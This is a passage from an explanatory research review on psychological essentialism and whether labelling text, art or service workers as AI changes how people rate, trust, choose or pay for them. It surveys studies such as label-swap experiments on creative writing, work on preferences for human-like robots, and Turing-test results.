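# Psychological essentialism and whether disclosing AI identity changes how people use AI

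## What are psychological essentialism and AI identity disclosure?

Psychological essentialism is the everyday belief that a thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. Psychologists use this idea to explain how children and adults think about animals, gold, paintings and one another. AI identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It became a practical matter once software could write and converse well enough for people to mistake it for a person. If people care about a thing's inner nature, learning that something is a machine should change how they treat it, and researchers have spent the past several years testing whether it does.

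*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) tested how 261 Japanese readers' views of an author changed when they were told that AI had helped write the text. The eighteen texts included a letter of encouragement to a friend in hospital. Readers rated the author of a text, then were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. The percentages were made up. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had written all the texts, and the wording was the same both times. Trust in the author and ratings of the author's caring, competence and likability fell as the stated share of AI rose. Trust, caring and likability fell further for personal letters than for factual descriptions. One reader said of a personal letter, "I just wanted some words of encouragement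 in their own voice."

Readers rated the same author before and after the revelation, so they could have guessed that the researchers expected a change, which may have enlarged the drop in ratings. They were also judging an invented author who was writing to somebody else, so the study does not show how the friend in the hospital bed would feel.

### The nature of a kind and the history of a single thing

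The modern account of essentialism goes back to Medin and Ortony (1989), in *Psychological essentialism*. As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues summarise it, people act as if concepts have essential properties that determine what belongs to a category and cause its visible features. The essence is a placeholder, since someone can be sure that something makes a tiger a tiger without being able to say what. Gelman (2004), in *Psychological essentialism in children*, points out that "striped, ferocious and large" cannot be the essence of a tiger in this sense, because those features are effects of the essence. The essence is whatever people suppose causes them, perhaps tiger DNA.

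Children show essentialist beliefs early, before anyone has taught them about genes. When told about a newborn kangaroo that grows up among goats, they typically say it will hop and have a pouch. By age four or five, many judge that a porcupine disguised as a cactus is still a porcupine. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, calls essentialism a cognitive bias and notes that real species have no inner property identical in every member.

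Calling a group a "kind" can be enough to prompt essentialist beliefs about it. In *Causal essentialism in kinds* (2013), Ahn, Taylor and colleagues invented categories with three features each and described them to 31 Yale undergraduates in two ways. One version described "a kind of animal called an egoogle", while the other, with the same features, said a high school student had given that name to the animals on the even-numbered pages of a web search. Students rated on an eight-point scale whether something shared by all and only the members caused those features. Ratings averaged 5.77 for the "kind" and 3.65 for the arbitrary grouping, and the gap appeared for man-made objects as well as for animals and illnesses. If people hear "AI" as the name of a kind, the label could give them a set of expectations, though this experiment did not test that.

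Critics dispute the mechanism that essentialism proposes. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued that people need only assume causal laws linking a kind to its features, with no essence in between. *Water Is and Is Not H2O*, a 2025 paper on chemists and laypeople, presents the flexibility of people's concepts as hard to reconcile with essentialism. Gelman herself reports that the components of the belief (sharp boundaries, inborn traits, stability and so on) do not always occur together. This report needs only the weaker claim that people expect a thing's category to indicate properties they cannot see.

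The owner of a wedding ring would not accept an exact copy, even though it is the same kind of object and made of the same gold, because they value the history of that particular ring. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) distinguishes this kind of history from an essence. An essence is inborn and shared by every member of a natural category, whereas a history is acquired and belongs to one individual. The paper's examples include a plain, dirty white bag that went to the moon with Neil Armstrong, and a lock of one's child's baby hair as opposed to clippings on a barbershop floor. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds drew a picture in front of a Winnie-the-Pooh doll, then said that a second, identical doll brought in afterward did not know what they had drawn. Gelman (2013) argued that history works for individual objects much as essence does for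 kinds, since people may treat both as hidden and as having effects.

Disclosing that AI is involved can change what people believe about a thing's kind or its history. Someone who learns that a chat partner is a machine revises their belief about what kind of thing they are talking to. If they learn that a machine wrote a friend's letter, their belief about the friend's kind stays the same, but their belief about the letter's history changes because the friend did not write it.

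Authenticity is how genuine people judge something to be, either in its origin or in its sincerity. The *Mona Lisa* is authentic by origin, and an apology is authentic if the person means it. Authenticity is distinct from how good something looks or how well it works, so a forged painting can be beautiful and an insincere apology can be well phrased. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better, such as ignoring an accurate computer forecast in favour of a worse human one. Researchers call the opposite preference algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion varies with the task. Nakano and colleagues cite work in which people accepted algorithms more readily for predicting the stock market than for recommending a romantic partner.

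### Four things that go by the name of disclosure

| Kind | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | The party they are interacting with is AI | A customer-service chat opens with "I'm an automated assistant" |
| Content label | AI made this text, image or recording | A robot icon sits above a piece of advice |
| Use disclosure | A person used AI in their own work | An applicant states that ChatGPT helped to draft the cover letter |
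| Intent disclosure | What the AI system is trying to achieve | A chatbot announces that it will try to change the user's mind about a tax |

Researchers often cite a study of one kind of disclosure as evidence about another. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) presents the effect of disclosure as unsettled because two earlier experiments disagree. In a 2019 experiment, readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when a notice said that the hosts had used an AI writing assistant. In a 2024 experiment, an "AI-generated" label on true and false content had no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers found it. Both results can be right, because the Airbnb notice was a use disclosure and readers were judging a person, while the 2024 notice was a content label and readers were judging claims.

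Who makes the disclosure may matter too. In the hospital-letter study, the experimenters, not the author, disclosed the AI's contribution. Lawmakers face the same distinctions when they decide what a company must tell its users.

### From a notice to an act

A disclosure changes what someone does only after four steps, any of which can fail. The person notices the disclosure. It changes a belief or revives one that had faded. The belief changes how the person values the words or the conversation partner, and that new valuation changes what the person does, such as buying, following advice or ending the conversation.

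People often fail to notice a disclosure. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, gave readers relationship advice and told them, with three reminders, that a human had written it, that an AI had, or nothing about the author. Of 931 participants, 288 could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards, though many of these had probably received no label, judging by the sizes of the groups that remained. Even among readers who did remember, the label had no effect that met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. For a second experiment, they printed the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot, and 103 of 616 participants still failed the recall check. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of spread; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5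 medium) and ratings of emotional empathy by 0.21. The analysis left out everyone who had forgotten the label, so a similar notice on an ordinary website would presumably have less effect.

What people believe about whether they are dealing with a human or an AI depends only loosely on the label. A label has no effect on readers who disbelieve it and little effect on those who have already guessed the source. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labeled as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive. Some suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped the supposed human, and this suspicion lowered their ratings.

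A changed belief may then leave the valuation about the same, because quality also matters. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the AI's advice scored 0.53 SD higher than the human advice on overall quality regardless of label, a difference twice the size of the label's effect. Disclosure could also matter little to readers of practical texts. One of Nakano and colleagues' participants, told that AI had edited a tenth of some equipment instructions, saw no reason to change the rating.

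Ratings mislead most at the last step, from valuation to action. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. An AI label might therefore change people's choices without changing their ratings, or lower their ratings without changing their choices. Studies that only use questionnaires cannot determine which happens.

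A label's effect can shrink quickly between people noticing it and acting on it. Suppose that five people in six notice a label, as in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, and that half of the people who reach each of three later steps complete it. Then about one person in ten acts differently. The one-half figure is invented, and real effects come in degrees, but a strong reaction among people who notice a label is compatible with a small change in the behavior of the whole population.

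### Who already knows?

What a disclosure can add depends on what the person believed beforehand. They may have thought the AI was human, been unsure whether it was, or already known it was an AI.

Some language models can now pass as human in a short conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was the human. When the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. The participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine, but most people using a chat window get no such warning.

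Warning people that they might be talking to an AI may help them recognize one in some settings. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In one, 21 women conversed with either an experimenter or an AI. Those who had no warning identified their partner correctly 52% of the time, which is about chance, while those who knew it might be a chatbot did so 85% of the time. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, and Jones and Bergen's judges, who were also alert to the possibility of an AI, did far worse against GPT-4.5. The persona instructions given to GPT-4.5 probably account for some of the difference.

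Being alert to AI barely helps people recognize it in written text. Of the 24 text results in Ramos's review, only two were clearly above chance, while all three results on synthetic voices were. Ramos's method produces wide margins of error, so some studies count as "no better than chance" even though people scored in the high fifties. Even those scores are too low to identify AI use reliably. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers' guesses about news from six models differed from their guesses about human-written news by only 0.04 SD. Readers improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then tired and began to call more of them fake.

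Joos and colleagues tested the more common case, in which a person drafts something and AI polishes it. Their 214 participants read LinkedIn posts written before 2020, some of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Google model had since reworked. Participants identified the reworked posts with 49% accuracy and assumed a human author when unsure, so most AI-assisted writing passes as human without a label. They rated both kinds of post equally trustworthy.

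*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Nakano and colleagues found that readers with more AI literacy were also more tolerant of AI authorship. If these two groups largely overlap, an AI label mainly informs readers who know less about AI and are less tolerant of AI authorship.

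When it is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote a text, people guess, and a wrong guess can hurt a human author. Some Amazon reviewers accuse books of being AI-written, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* does not establish whether those accusations are correct. Disclosure can help human authors who might be wrongly suspected. When Nakano and colleagues told readers that a text contained no AI-generated content, many thought better of its author.

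In the third situation, the user has opened a chatbot on purpose, so an identity disclosure can at most remind them of what they already know. Users who know they are talking to a chatbot can still feel differently about it. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant said that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying", while another found its message kind despite knowing that it was automated.

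The oldest evidence suggests that knowing they are using a machine changes how people treat it rather little. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Thirty years later Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass reported in *The Media Equation* that people who evaluated a computer on that same computer reviewed it more kindly than people who did so on another machine. The users were experienced and denied doing this. People still treat machines socially, and *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites studies in which they thank voice assistants and feel sympathy for robotic pets. Nobody had deceived any of these people about what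 the machine was, so a disclosure would have had no false belief to correct. But thanking a voice assistant takes little effort, and politeness is weak evidence about what people will pay for, believe or grow attached to.

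## Why would people value the same words less when a machine wrote them?

The essentialist explanation for how readers reacted to the hospital letter is that they care about its history, including who wrote it, as well as its wording, just as the owner of a wedding ring cares about the ring's history. Psychologists developed this explanation by studying toys, paintings and second-hand sweaters, years before software could write a convincing letter, and it needs some adjustment to apply to text.

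### Toys, paintings and sweaters

*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) describes showing young children a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet and the children were three to six years old. The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the blanket a child sleeps with, than for a favorite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above an identical copy, but they did not prefer the original of another kind of valuable object. If they had only doubted that the machine made good copies, they should have preferred the original of both the Queen's possession and the other object.

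Children also seem to think minds are harder to copy than bodies. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom appeared to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought the second hamster had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories.

For adults, the classic case is art. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which participants read about an original object and its duplicate. They varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came about. The results supported the idea that people prefer an original painting both because it records a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it. Bartels, Newman and Smith later found that people think about artworks more the way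 they think about persons than the way they think about ordinary objects. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes a New York street stall where a vendor sold two canvases for $30 each to a buyer who did not know that Banksy had painted them. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market.

The idea that touch matters comes from research on perceived essence transfer, or contagion, the belief that contact passes some of a person's inner nature into an object. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, compared it with two simpler reasons for wanting a film star's sweater, that it reminds the buyer of the star or that somebody else will pay more for it later. In their first experiment, 245 people each named a celebrity or an acquaintance they considered very moral, very immoral or a mixture, then rated a sweater, a watch and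 a pair of gloves belonging to that person. Chan, Jin and colleagues, in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, calculate from the published statistics that the owner's moral character accounted for about 22% of the variation in how much people valued the objects, and fame for about 5%. Moral character strongly affected how much people wanted to touch the person or the object, while fame strongly affected whether they thought others would pay for the object.

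The second experiment, with 455 people, varied how much contact a celebrity had with an object. More contact made people more interested in buying from a celebrity they admired and less interested in buying from one they despised. Emphasizing resale demand increased their interest in both cases. This contrast is the main evidence for essence, because a reseller would have no reason to care whether a despised celebrity had actually worn the sweater. But on the statistics that Chan and colleagues list, the drop for despised celebrities was too small to distinguish from chance.

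Auction prices show a similar pattern. Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* describes a 2014 study in which Newman and Bloom examined sales of 1,297 objects connected with John F. Kennedy, 288 with Marilyn Monroe and 489 with the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis judged how much each owner had probably handled each object. Relative to the auction house's estimates, objects with more contact tended to sell for more if they were connected with Kennedy or Monroe, and for slightly less if they were connected with Madoff. The relationship disappeared above $10,000. Newman and Bloom also asked 435 people to bid on an imaginary sweater. Sterilizing it cut bids by 14.5% if its owner was an admired celebrity and raised them by 17.2% if people despised the owner. A ban on resale cut bids for the admired celebrity's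 sweater by only 8.9%.

These experiments come from a period whose findings often fail to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 positive claims published between 2009 and 2018 (55%) held up in new tests. When Chan and colleagues planned a direct replication of the celebrity study with 1,200 participants, they knew of no published one. A journal platform approved their plan in May 2025 (Chambers, 2025, *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*).

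### From touch to expression

Touch cannot explain why readers care who wrote an email, because the writer never physically handles it. Stavrova and colleagues argue in *Contamination without contact* (2016) that a maker's intentions can taint a work without physical contact. They found the effect for music as well as for things people can see, and traced it to the belief that some of the maker's essence had passed into the work.

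In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) argue, without relying on contagion, that people value an artwork because its maker expressed something personal and controlled how that expression took physical form. In six experiments they varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made and whether a person or software designed it. Human making added value when the object's purpose was symbolic, but not when people judged it by its function or beauty. They conclude, contrary to Newman and Bloom, that neither physical touch nor creative performance explains the added value. They also imagine a program that produces new motifs that are in the style of the painter Piet Mondrian and that an expert could not tell from his own. They expect that people would still value these motifs less, even though each would be as unique as a real one.

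This account fits the hospital letter fairly well. A letter of encouragement is meant to express something, while a factual description mostly is not, which matches the larger drops that Nakano and colleagues found for personal letters. The part about physical form fits less well. Kreuzbauer and colleagues tie value to a single object, but a reader moved by a novel does not mind owning one of a million identical copies. The value of text must therefore come mostly from what it expresses.

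If people want a human source, telling them about a person behind the machine should make them value its work more. Beyer (2022) describes five experiments by Jago, Carroll and Lin on an invented AI agent named Cyrill. Participants who read that a famous computer scientist had developed Cyrill rated the expected authenticity of its work 5.18 out of 7, higher than other participants did. This story raised the ratings more than giving the AI humanlike qualities did. In another experiment, people saw a painting generated by an algorithm. Those who also read a short description of the artist behind it thought it more authentic and were willing to pay more for it, but were no more likely to say that a museum should display it. The story about Cyrill also said that its developer had put "a great deal of thought and effort" into it, so it may have raised the ratings by suggesting effort.

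### Robots that pass for people

Most people who prefer a human to a machine can point to something the machine does badly. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that reason by asking people to imagine robots indistinguishable from humans. Speciesism means giving beings different moral worth because of their species. In the last five of the six experiments, the robots did commercial or industrial work, where biology should matter little.

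In the first experiment, 204 people saw a photograph and said how comfortable they would feel with the person or robot in it. Present-day robots scored 4.30 out of 10. Photographs of people scored 7.01 when the caption called them people and 5.67 when it called them advanced robots, a gap of 0.54 SD between identical images. In the second experiment, 301 people saw a photograph of a pharmacy employee. They expected to be more comfortable with her if they thought she was human (9.11) than if they thought she was a perfectly humanlike robot (5.35). They rated her 8.60 for having consciousness and a soul when they thought she was human, but 1.68 when they thought she was a robot. That was not far above the 0.90 for Erica, a real robot that is clearly not human.

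To find out why, researchers in the third experiment had 201 people read about a robot that would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could do everything that human employees do. Participants still rated its service at 5.27, against 6.83 for a human's. They also rated the robot at 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, against 7.01 for the human. These ratings are consistent with people thinking that the robot is not alive, inferring that it lacks these inner qualities, and therefore expecting worse service. But the researchers did not vary beliefs about biology independently of the robot label, so the order of these steps is an assumption. Participants also gave the real human only 7.62 out of 10 for being a living, biological organism, so some may have answered carelessly or doubted the story.

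In the fourth experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then saw a picture of Erica. Those who heard the case for robot minds were more comfortable with the idea of a shop staffed by robots (5.11 versus 3.88) and more interested in a robot companion (3.50 versus 1.87). This is the best evidence in the paper that beliefs about inner qualities cause discomfort, but the lecture might also have persuaded people that robots will be more capable, and the researchers did not ask about that.

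The fifth experiment comes closest to a real disclosure. One group rated a shop employee they believed was human, learned that she was a robot, and rated her again. In the final sample of 610 people, participants rated the human 6.44, the robot 5.67 when they knew from the start that she was a robot, and the robot 5.53 when they learned it later. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so first believing the robot was human did not lead to a higher rating once people knew. However, participants only looked at a picture, and the result might differ if people learned they were talking to a robot after an enjoyable hour of conversation.

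Two days earlier, the same people had answered questions about the moral standing of robots, such as whether robots will always count for less than humans. When people knew about the robot from the start, only the 65% who held such views more strongly rated it lower than the human, by about 1.3 points. The others rated the two about equally. Among people who learned late, ratings fell regardless of their earlier views, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt deceived.

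The last experiment tested whether people deny robots an inner life when doing so is convenient. Some of its 519 participants read that the perfect robots worked in radioactive mines until the radiation killed them. These people rated the robots as less able to understand harm (40 out of 100, against 47 in a control group) and showed them much less moral concern (35 against 51). Reading that the robots wore out with age had no such effect. Perhaps people start with what they want to do to a robot and adjust their view of its nature to fit. The participants may also have reasoned that no decent employer would send a conscious being into such a mine.

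"Denial" is a loaded word for some of these results, because a person can accept that a robot behaves exactly like a human and still have respectable philosophical reasons to doubt that it feels anything. The experiments show that such doubts affect people's preferences about where to shop.

### Can training data carry a human essence?

Language models learn from text that people wrote. Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, tested whether reminding consumers of this makes AI products more attractive. They predicted that people would feel some human essence had passed into the system, though no human had touched it. To measure this feeling, they showed people seven pairs of circles labeled "Human" and "AI", from barely touching to almost fully overlapping, and asked which pair showed how much human essence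 the system contained.

Participants in the first study imagined a self-driving car heading towards them as they crossed a road. Some read that its AI had learned from how millions of real drivers would react. Their intention to buy such a car averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale, against 3.21 for people who read nothing about training. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Reading about the training did not reliably change which circles people chose. A repeat with 298 people found almost no difference in purchase intention (3.71 against 3.66). A third study, in which 273 students considered ready-made meals developed by an AI trained on people's tastes, also found almost no difference (4.67 against 4.54).

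The second and third studies did find a small indirect effect. The explanation made people see slightly more human essence in the AI, and people who saw more essence were more willing to buy. The effect was less than a fifth of a point, and in the meals study it could not be distinguished from zero once the researchers controlled for people's existing attitudes to AI. A fourth study, on companion robots for elderly parents, found weak evidence that the explanation put off people who already trusted AI a great deal.

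In the first study, people who read about the human drivers thought the car about as likely to stop in time as others did (69 against 68 on a 100-point scale). The effect on their purchase intentions therefore probably didn't come from a belief that the car drove better, which favors essence over competence as the explanation. But the effect did not appear in two later studies, so it is weak evidence for any mechanism. The circles may also have measured how similar to humans people thought the AI was, rather than whether they believed a human essence had passed into it.

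### Other reasons to mark down a machine

It can be reasonable to expect AI output to be worse. Chatbots wrote badly for most of their history, and readers can often tell that medical advice is fluent but not whether it is correct, so an AI label gives them a clue about its accuracy. People do respond to ability. In the pharmacy experiment, they were more comfortable with the perfect robot than with Erica. Work that Dharmaputri and colleagues cite also finds that algorithm aversion is stronger for creative and emotional tasks, where until recently it was sensible to expect machines to be weak.

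People may also value a machine's words less because they assume less effort went into them. They use the labor that seems to have gone into a work as a clue to its quality, which is known as the effort heuristic. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI art, cites research in which people credited works labeled as AI-made with less effort and less creative value than identical works labeled as human. In a personal message, effort is also evidence of affection. Someone who receives a letter from a friend may value the hour the friend spent on it more than any particular sentence.

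A third explanation is that AI threatens human uniqueness. People who think creativity and empathy set humans apart have a motive to belittle a machine that seems to have them. The professor who argued for robot minds made participants feel more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines, raising that rating from 4.08 to 5.06 out of 10. Yet the same participants became more comfortable with robots, so something else outweighed the threat in that experiment.

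Others object on moral grounds. Dolese argues that AI art provokes anger because people think it violates norms about authorship, and notes the disputes over appropriation and copyright. This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no new data. In the late-unmasking experiment, even people with no particular prejudice against robots reacted badly, which gives the hypothesis some indirect support if deception was the cause. A reader of the hospital letter could object more personally that a friend ought to write such a letter without help.

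Finally, people may value a machine's words less because they worry about human jobs. This worry seems common, since De Freitas and colleagues' participants rated the threat to jobs above 6 out of 10 whichever professor they heard. But their comfort with robots changed while the worry stayed the same. They also preferred perfect robots to clumsy ones, although a perfect robot could presumably replace more workers. Concern about jobs might still explain part of the remaining gap between robots and people, but it cannot explain the hospital letter, because nobody is paid to write it.

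### Where the explanations disagree

The table sets out what each explanation implies in its simplest form.

| Explanation | When the words are identical | When AI proves its competence | As people grow used to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing human essence or expression | Penalty, mainly for personal or symbolic work | No change | Little change, unless people revise their idea of what AI is |
| A guess that AI is worse | Penalty, mainly where readers cannot check quality | Penalty shrinks or reverses | Tracks AI's actual performance |
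| Lack of effort | Penalty, larger where effort shows care | No change | Persists while people think AI work is easy |
| Threat to human uniqueness | Penalty, mainly for abilities people think are uniquely human | Penalty grows | Fades if people redefine what is uniquely human |
| Moral objection | Penalty, depending on how people think the AI was made and used | No change | Fades only if norms change |
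| Concern for livelihoods | Penalty for work that people do for pay | Penalty grows | Tracks job losses |

Much of the evidence on AI labels comes from label-swap experiments, in which people see the same content under different source labels so that any difference in their responses comes from the label. For art, Dolese describes the bias against AI labels as subtle but persistent. These experiments alone cannot settle the cause, because all six explanations in the table predict a penalty even when the words are identical. Using identical text removes real differences in quality, but readers can still suspect hidden faults.

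Showing people that an AI is competent would better separate these explanations, because the penalty should shrink under one, grow under two and stay the same under the rest. The closest evidence is that participants marked down robots even when De Freitas and colleagues stipulated that the robots could do everything a human employee could. Anyone who believed this had no practical reason to expect worse service, which counts against assumptions about quality as a complete explanation. But participants only read that the robots were competent. None of these experiments let people watch an AI outperform humans and then measured the effect of the label again.

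Kreuzbauer and colleagues found that people preferred human-made objects only when the objects were symbolic. If this preference came from concern for livelihoods, it should also extend to plain, functional bowls, because machines that make those put potters out of work too. The experiments predate generative AI, however, and people today may have moral or economic worries about it that they didn't have about software in 2015.

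Effort and essence are much harder to tell apart, because human work normally involves both. A study could separate them by comparing, for example, a letter that a friend wrote alone in a minute with one that a friend spent an hour refining with AI. Readers should prefer the AI-refined letter if they value effort and the quick one if they value the friend's own expression, although an hour of refining might persuade some readers that the words had become the friend's own.

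Researchers in this area have rarely measured essentialist belief itself. De Freitas and colleagues asked whether robots had particular traits, such as a soul, and their questionnaire on prejudice concerned moral rank and rights. Nazir, Lebrun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, asked people to compare cartoon robots on "essentialized human qualities", meaning traits such as creativity and talkativeness that earlier research had found people regard as part of human nature. Participants judged which of two robots seemed more creative, for example, but not whether robots have a hidden nature. The overlapping-circles measure comes closest to measuring essentialist belief, and its results were weak.

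Researchers could ask a better question by adapting one that Ahn and colleagues asked about invented animals: whether something AI systems share causes their features. If essentialism explains the penalty, the readers who most strongly agree that such a cause exists should mark down an AI-labeled letter the most, even after allowing for how good they expect AI writing to be and how much effort they think the letter took.

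## Does an AI label change how people rate a work and what they pay for it?

Experiments have repeatedly found that people rate a poem or story slightly lower when they believe AI wrote it. It is less clear whether they also pay less for it. Experiments with real money have mostly found no difference, but figures from some online shops suggest a large one.

### What swapping the label isolates

In a label-swap experiment, everyone sees the same work, but researchers randomly tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group has many more people who already like that kind of work, so a difference between the groups' ratings reflects what they believe about the source.

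Label-swap experiments do not compare the best human work with the best AI work. They also tell people who made a work, whereas people browsing online usually have to judge for themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named a favorite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite. Whatever people thought of AI art in general, between a third and two fifths of them picked an AI-made favorite and believed that a person had made it. With an accurate label, they would have learned something unwelcome about a picture they already loved. Label-swap experiments seldom test how people react to learning the source after they have formed an opinion, because the label usually appears before or beside the work.

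### Sixteen experiments on one penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of label-swap experiments on creative writing, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, participants read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT and were told that either AI or a human writer had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, or 0.24 SD, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary of the paper. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

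Raj and colleagues spent most of the project trying to make the penalty disappear.

| What they changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | Narration affected it for enjoyment of poems but not for quality; a test with prose was inconclusive |
| Poetry or prose; positive, negative or neutral emotion | No reliable change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for alien stories at first, but a repeat did not confirm this |
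| Asking readers to judge the text as art, or on quality and coherence | No change |
| Having readers first read about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and other human touches | Larger in one experiment, no change in four others |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI's help | About as large as for AI alone |
| Using prize-winning stories by human authors | Still there |

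Articles praising AI's abilities changed what people believed about AI, but the penalty stayed the same. This suggests that readers didn't mark AI down only because they expected it to write badly.

Labeling the prize-winning stories as the work of "a person using AI" lowered the appeal of the writing by 0.390 points, almost the same as the 0.393-point drop for "AI". The labels did not say how much the AI had contributed, so readers may have assumed that it did most of the writing. In Nakano and colleagues' study of the hospital letter, which stated the AI's share, ratings of the author fell further as that share rose.

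Perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty more consistently than anything else the team measured. In eight studies, readers rated how authentic the writing seemed, and adjusting for those ratings removed about nine tenths of the label's effect. This technique, called mediation analysis, cannot show that a loss of authenticity caused the lower ratings. Readers judged both the story and its authenticity after seeing the label, and someone who dislikes a story may call it inauthentic as a result. In some of the experiments, adjusting for perceived effort also removed the label's effect, so the results do not show whether the essence or the effort explanation is correct.

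### Choosing a passage, rating an article

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) measured choices instead of ratings. The researchers took 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The 556 participants saw pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style.

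Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Correct labels reduced that to 47.8%, while swapped labels, which presented GPT-4's version as human writing, raised it to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin report the 13.7-point difference between the two labeled conditions as the bias. Only about half of it (7.5 points) comes from correctly labeling GPT-4's version as AI, and the rest (6.2 points) comes from falsely labeling it as human. Some of the 6.2-point gain may reflect literary prestige, because the human label named Queneau and the translator. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with language models as judges.

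In the main experiment, 13 language models judged the same pairs. They chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time under a correct label and 64.1% under a false one, a difference of 34.3 points. The plain labels produced a similar difference. Organizations already use language models to grade essays and screen job applications, so admitting to AI use may hurt a writer more when a language model judges the work than when a person does.

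Human readers weren't swayed by the label when a style had a rule they could check. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. When that version was labeled as human-written, 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. The models chose it more often under the human label, in 23 of 36 choices compared with 11 of 38 under the correct label.

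The penalty was much smaller for a news article. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article and told some of them that AI tools had helped create it. Participants rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it. Disclosure lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the drop did not depend on the author's apparent race or gender. About a fifth of participants could not recall whether they had seen a disclosure, which would have weakened its effect. Readers may also care less about who wrote a factual article than about who wrote a poem.

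### Bidding for the end of a story

Rating a work is free, so ratings may not predict what people do with their own money. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues asked 864 readers whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The AI label had no detectable effect on their answers. But it also had no clear effect on how appealing they found the story, unless the AI had a name, a gender and a picture.

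Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether an AI label changes how much money and time people will give up to finish a story. In December 2024 they recruited 654 people in the United States, gave them a short biography of the author Jason Brown, and told them they would read a story representative of his writing. GPT-4 had in fact written the story, which was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT was the author, while the rest still believed it was Brown. The story broke off as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. To read the ending, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes typing out text, and they stated how much of each they would be willing to give.

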